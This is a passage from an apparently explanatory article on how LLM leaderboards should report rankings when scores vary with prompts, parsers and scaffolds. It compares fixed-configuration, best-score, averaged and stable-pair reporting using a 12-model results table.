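Similarly, changing a harness's parser or prompt affects the score on some questions more than on others. If the affected questions differ by family, models that are nearly tied should change order first. A parser that rejects most of one family's answers can change the order far more, as the MATH rescoring showed, because the rejections all lower that family's scores and don't cancel out.

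### Four reporting rules applied to the same models

When a leaderboard's order depends on the configuration, its maintainers have to choose what to report. They can fix one configuration for every model, use each model's best configuration, report an average or a range over many configurations, or rank only the pairs of models whose order is the same under every configuration. Parupudi's results show how much the choice matters. The table ranks the 12 models by their score under the reference configuration, by their highest score under any of the 26 configurations, and by their lowest.

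| Model | Reference, % (rank) | Highest, % (rank) | Lowest, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 (1) | 88.6 (1) | 30.6 (9) |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 (2) | 83.2 (4) | 52.0 (2) |
| gemma4-26b-a4b | 82.5 (3) | 84.0 (2) | 30.2 (10) |
| qwen3-30b-a3b | 82.2 (4) | 83.5 (3) | 51.4 (3) |
| gemma4-12b | 80.0 (5) | 81.0 (5) | 28.4 (12) |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9 (6) | 80.4 (6) | 55.9 (1) |
| qwen3-32b | 79.9 (6) | 80.2 (7) | 38.0 (8) |
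| qwen3-4b | 74.7 (8) | 75.4 (8) | 39.8 (6) |
| gemma4-e4b | 69.9 (9) | 70.5 (9) | 28.9 (11) |
| llama3.1-8b | 64.1 (10) | 64.5 (11) | 45.8 (5) |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 (11) | 66.1 (10) | 47.6 (4) |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7 (12) | 60.8 (12) | 39.5 (7) |

Ranking by highest score changes little, because the reference configuration already suits most of these models. Ranking by lowest score puts qwen3-14b first and the Gemma models in the last four places. These two rankings order 35 of the 66 model pairs differently, so they are practically unrelated.

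### One configuration for every model

A fixed configuration shows only which model scores higher in that set-up, but this is much better than comparing scores from different sources. *OLMES* collects published ARC-Challenge scores, and Llama2-7B beat Falcon-7B in all five set-ups in the collection that tested both models, including OLMES itself. Yet comparing Falcon-7B's 47.9% on the Open LLM Leaderboard with Llama2-7B's 45.9% in Meta's own paper would put Falcon-7B ahead.

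OLMES is a standard for testing base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It prescribes the wording, the spaces before the option letters, five hand-picked examples per benchmark and the correction for answer length, and gives reasons for each choice. Prescribing the length correction seems to lower scores only slightly, because on every benchmark, scores with the prescribed correction were on average within 1.1 points of each model's best.

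OLMES doesn't fix the answer format. Each model answers every benchmark both with lettered options and in the cloze format, and the better score counts. This avoids the floor on weak models' scores and the compression of strong models' scores, but neighbouring scores can come from different tasks. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2-1.6B scores 50.6% with lettered options and Falcon-7B scores 49.7% in the cloze format. The gap is smaller than the noise, and the order of the two models also depends partly on whether the formats are comparable.

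For agents, the equivalent is to use the same locked scaffold for every model. Zhang and colleagues accept this as valid but note that any scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. The objection is serious and applies equally to prompts and parsers, because a fixed configuration can produce a very precise ranking that holds nowhere else. A locked scaffold also hides what a developer could gain by improving it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want every agent result to include a "harness card" listing the tools, context handling, retry rules and similar settings. Readers can then see which set-up produced a ranking, but not how the models would have ranked under another.

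### Each model's best configuration

Each model's best result shows how well it can do when someone adapts the set-up to it. This is useful to a company that will tune its prompts for whichever model it buys. Using best results also prevents the complaint that a leaderboard used the wrong prompt for a model.

The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true score is 60% under each of ten configurations, and each observed score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten observed scores will average 62.3%. Testing every configuration on the same questions correlates the errors and reduces this bias, but a developer who tries 50 prompts still has an advantage over one who tries five.

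The choice of the best configuration is unstable on small samples. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) tests several prompts on Mistral, Phi and Qwen models with different random seeds. With 50 GSM8K questions, the prompt that won most often came first in only about 40% of the runs. A leaderboard can remove the bias by choosing the configuration on one set of questions and scoring the model on another, much as Zheng and Yang did with owners, but it would still have to give every model the same number of attempts.

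The result also has little bearing on users who don't tune anything. Gemma4-31b has the highest best score in the table above, but that score would be a poor guide for someone whose software uses one of the likelihood prompts.

### An average or a range over many configurations

An average estimates how a model does under a configuration drawn at random from a chosen set. Mizrahi and colleagues propose a score that combines it with the best result:

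combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

A model with a best score of 0.80 and an average of 0.60 gets a combined score of 0.64, while one with a best of 0.75 and an average of 0.70 gets 0.71 and ranks higher despite its lower best score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this combined score when choosing a model for a product with many functions, such as a chatbot, which has to be both capable and steady.

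For agents, averaging over scaffolds reduces an error that adding tasks can't. Hardy and colleagues use a formula that divides the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold by the number of scaffolds. If that variance is as large as the variance of the models' lasting differences, one scaffold can rank the models with a reliability of at most 0.5, however many tasks there are. Four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8.

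Averaging across configurations requires choosing which ones to include and how much each counts. Suppose P leads Q by 4 points under each of 24 generation configurations and trails by 25 under each of two likelihood configurations. Averaged over all 26, P leads by 1.8 points. If generation and likelihood scoring count equally, P trails by 10.5. Neither set of weights is neutral, so averaging replaces the choice of configuration with a choice of weights, which readers are less likely to notice.

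Parupudi recommends showing a range of scores, which needs no weights. But a range is nearly useless for ordering models, because every range in the table above overlaps with every other one: the highest minimum score is 55.9%, below the lowest maximum score of 60.8%. Even mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b have overlapping ranges, although llama3.2-3b never comes out ahead. The two models' scores tend to rise and fall together, which separate ranges don't show.

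### Ordering only the pairs that keep their order

Comparing models pair by pair within each configuration keeps that information. A leaderboard then places one model above another only if it leads under every configuration in the set, and otherwise reports no order between them. The results can't contradict one another, because if model A always beats B and B always beats C, then A always beats C.

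Of the 11 pairs of adjacent models in Parupudi's reference ranking, only the pair mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b would keep its order. Allowing one exception in 26 configurations would add the pair qwen3-32b and qwen3-4b. Each of the other nine pairs reverses under at least eight configurations.

This is also the rule's main weakness, because a reader who has to choose a model may get no answer. A single odd configuration can leave a pair unordered, and adding configurations can only remove pairs from the order. Mixtral-8x7b's three-question lead over llama3.3-70b under one likelihood prompt is enough to leave that pair unordered, despite llama3.3-70b's large lead under the reference configuration. Counting a reversal only when the new lead exceeds the noise would keep this small lead from blocking the comparison, but it wouldn't settle whether the likelihood prompts belong in the set of configurations.

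A milder version discards unstable verdicts instead of unstable pairs. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, a judge model compared answers from four models in pairs and saw each pair in both orders. The verdict stayed the same in 950 of 1,200 comparisons, and the other 250 were counted as ties. The resulting ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamplings of the data, and a second judge from another model family reproduced it. So a ranking can stay the same when about a fifth of its verdicts are discarded, at least when it covers four clearly different models and only the order of presentation varies.

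Finding stable pairs is expensive because every model must be run again for each new configuration. A leaderboard could save money by running the extra configurations only for near ties, where Zheng and Yang found most of the excess reversals. This would catch leads too small to trust, but it would have missed gemma4-31b's fall under the likelihood prompts, because that model had led the reference ranking by almost 5 points.
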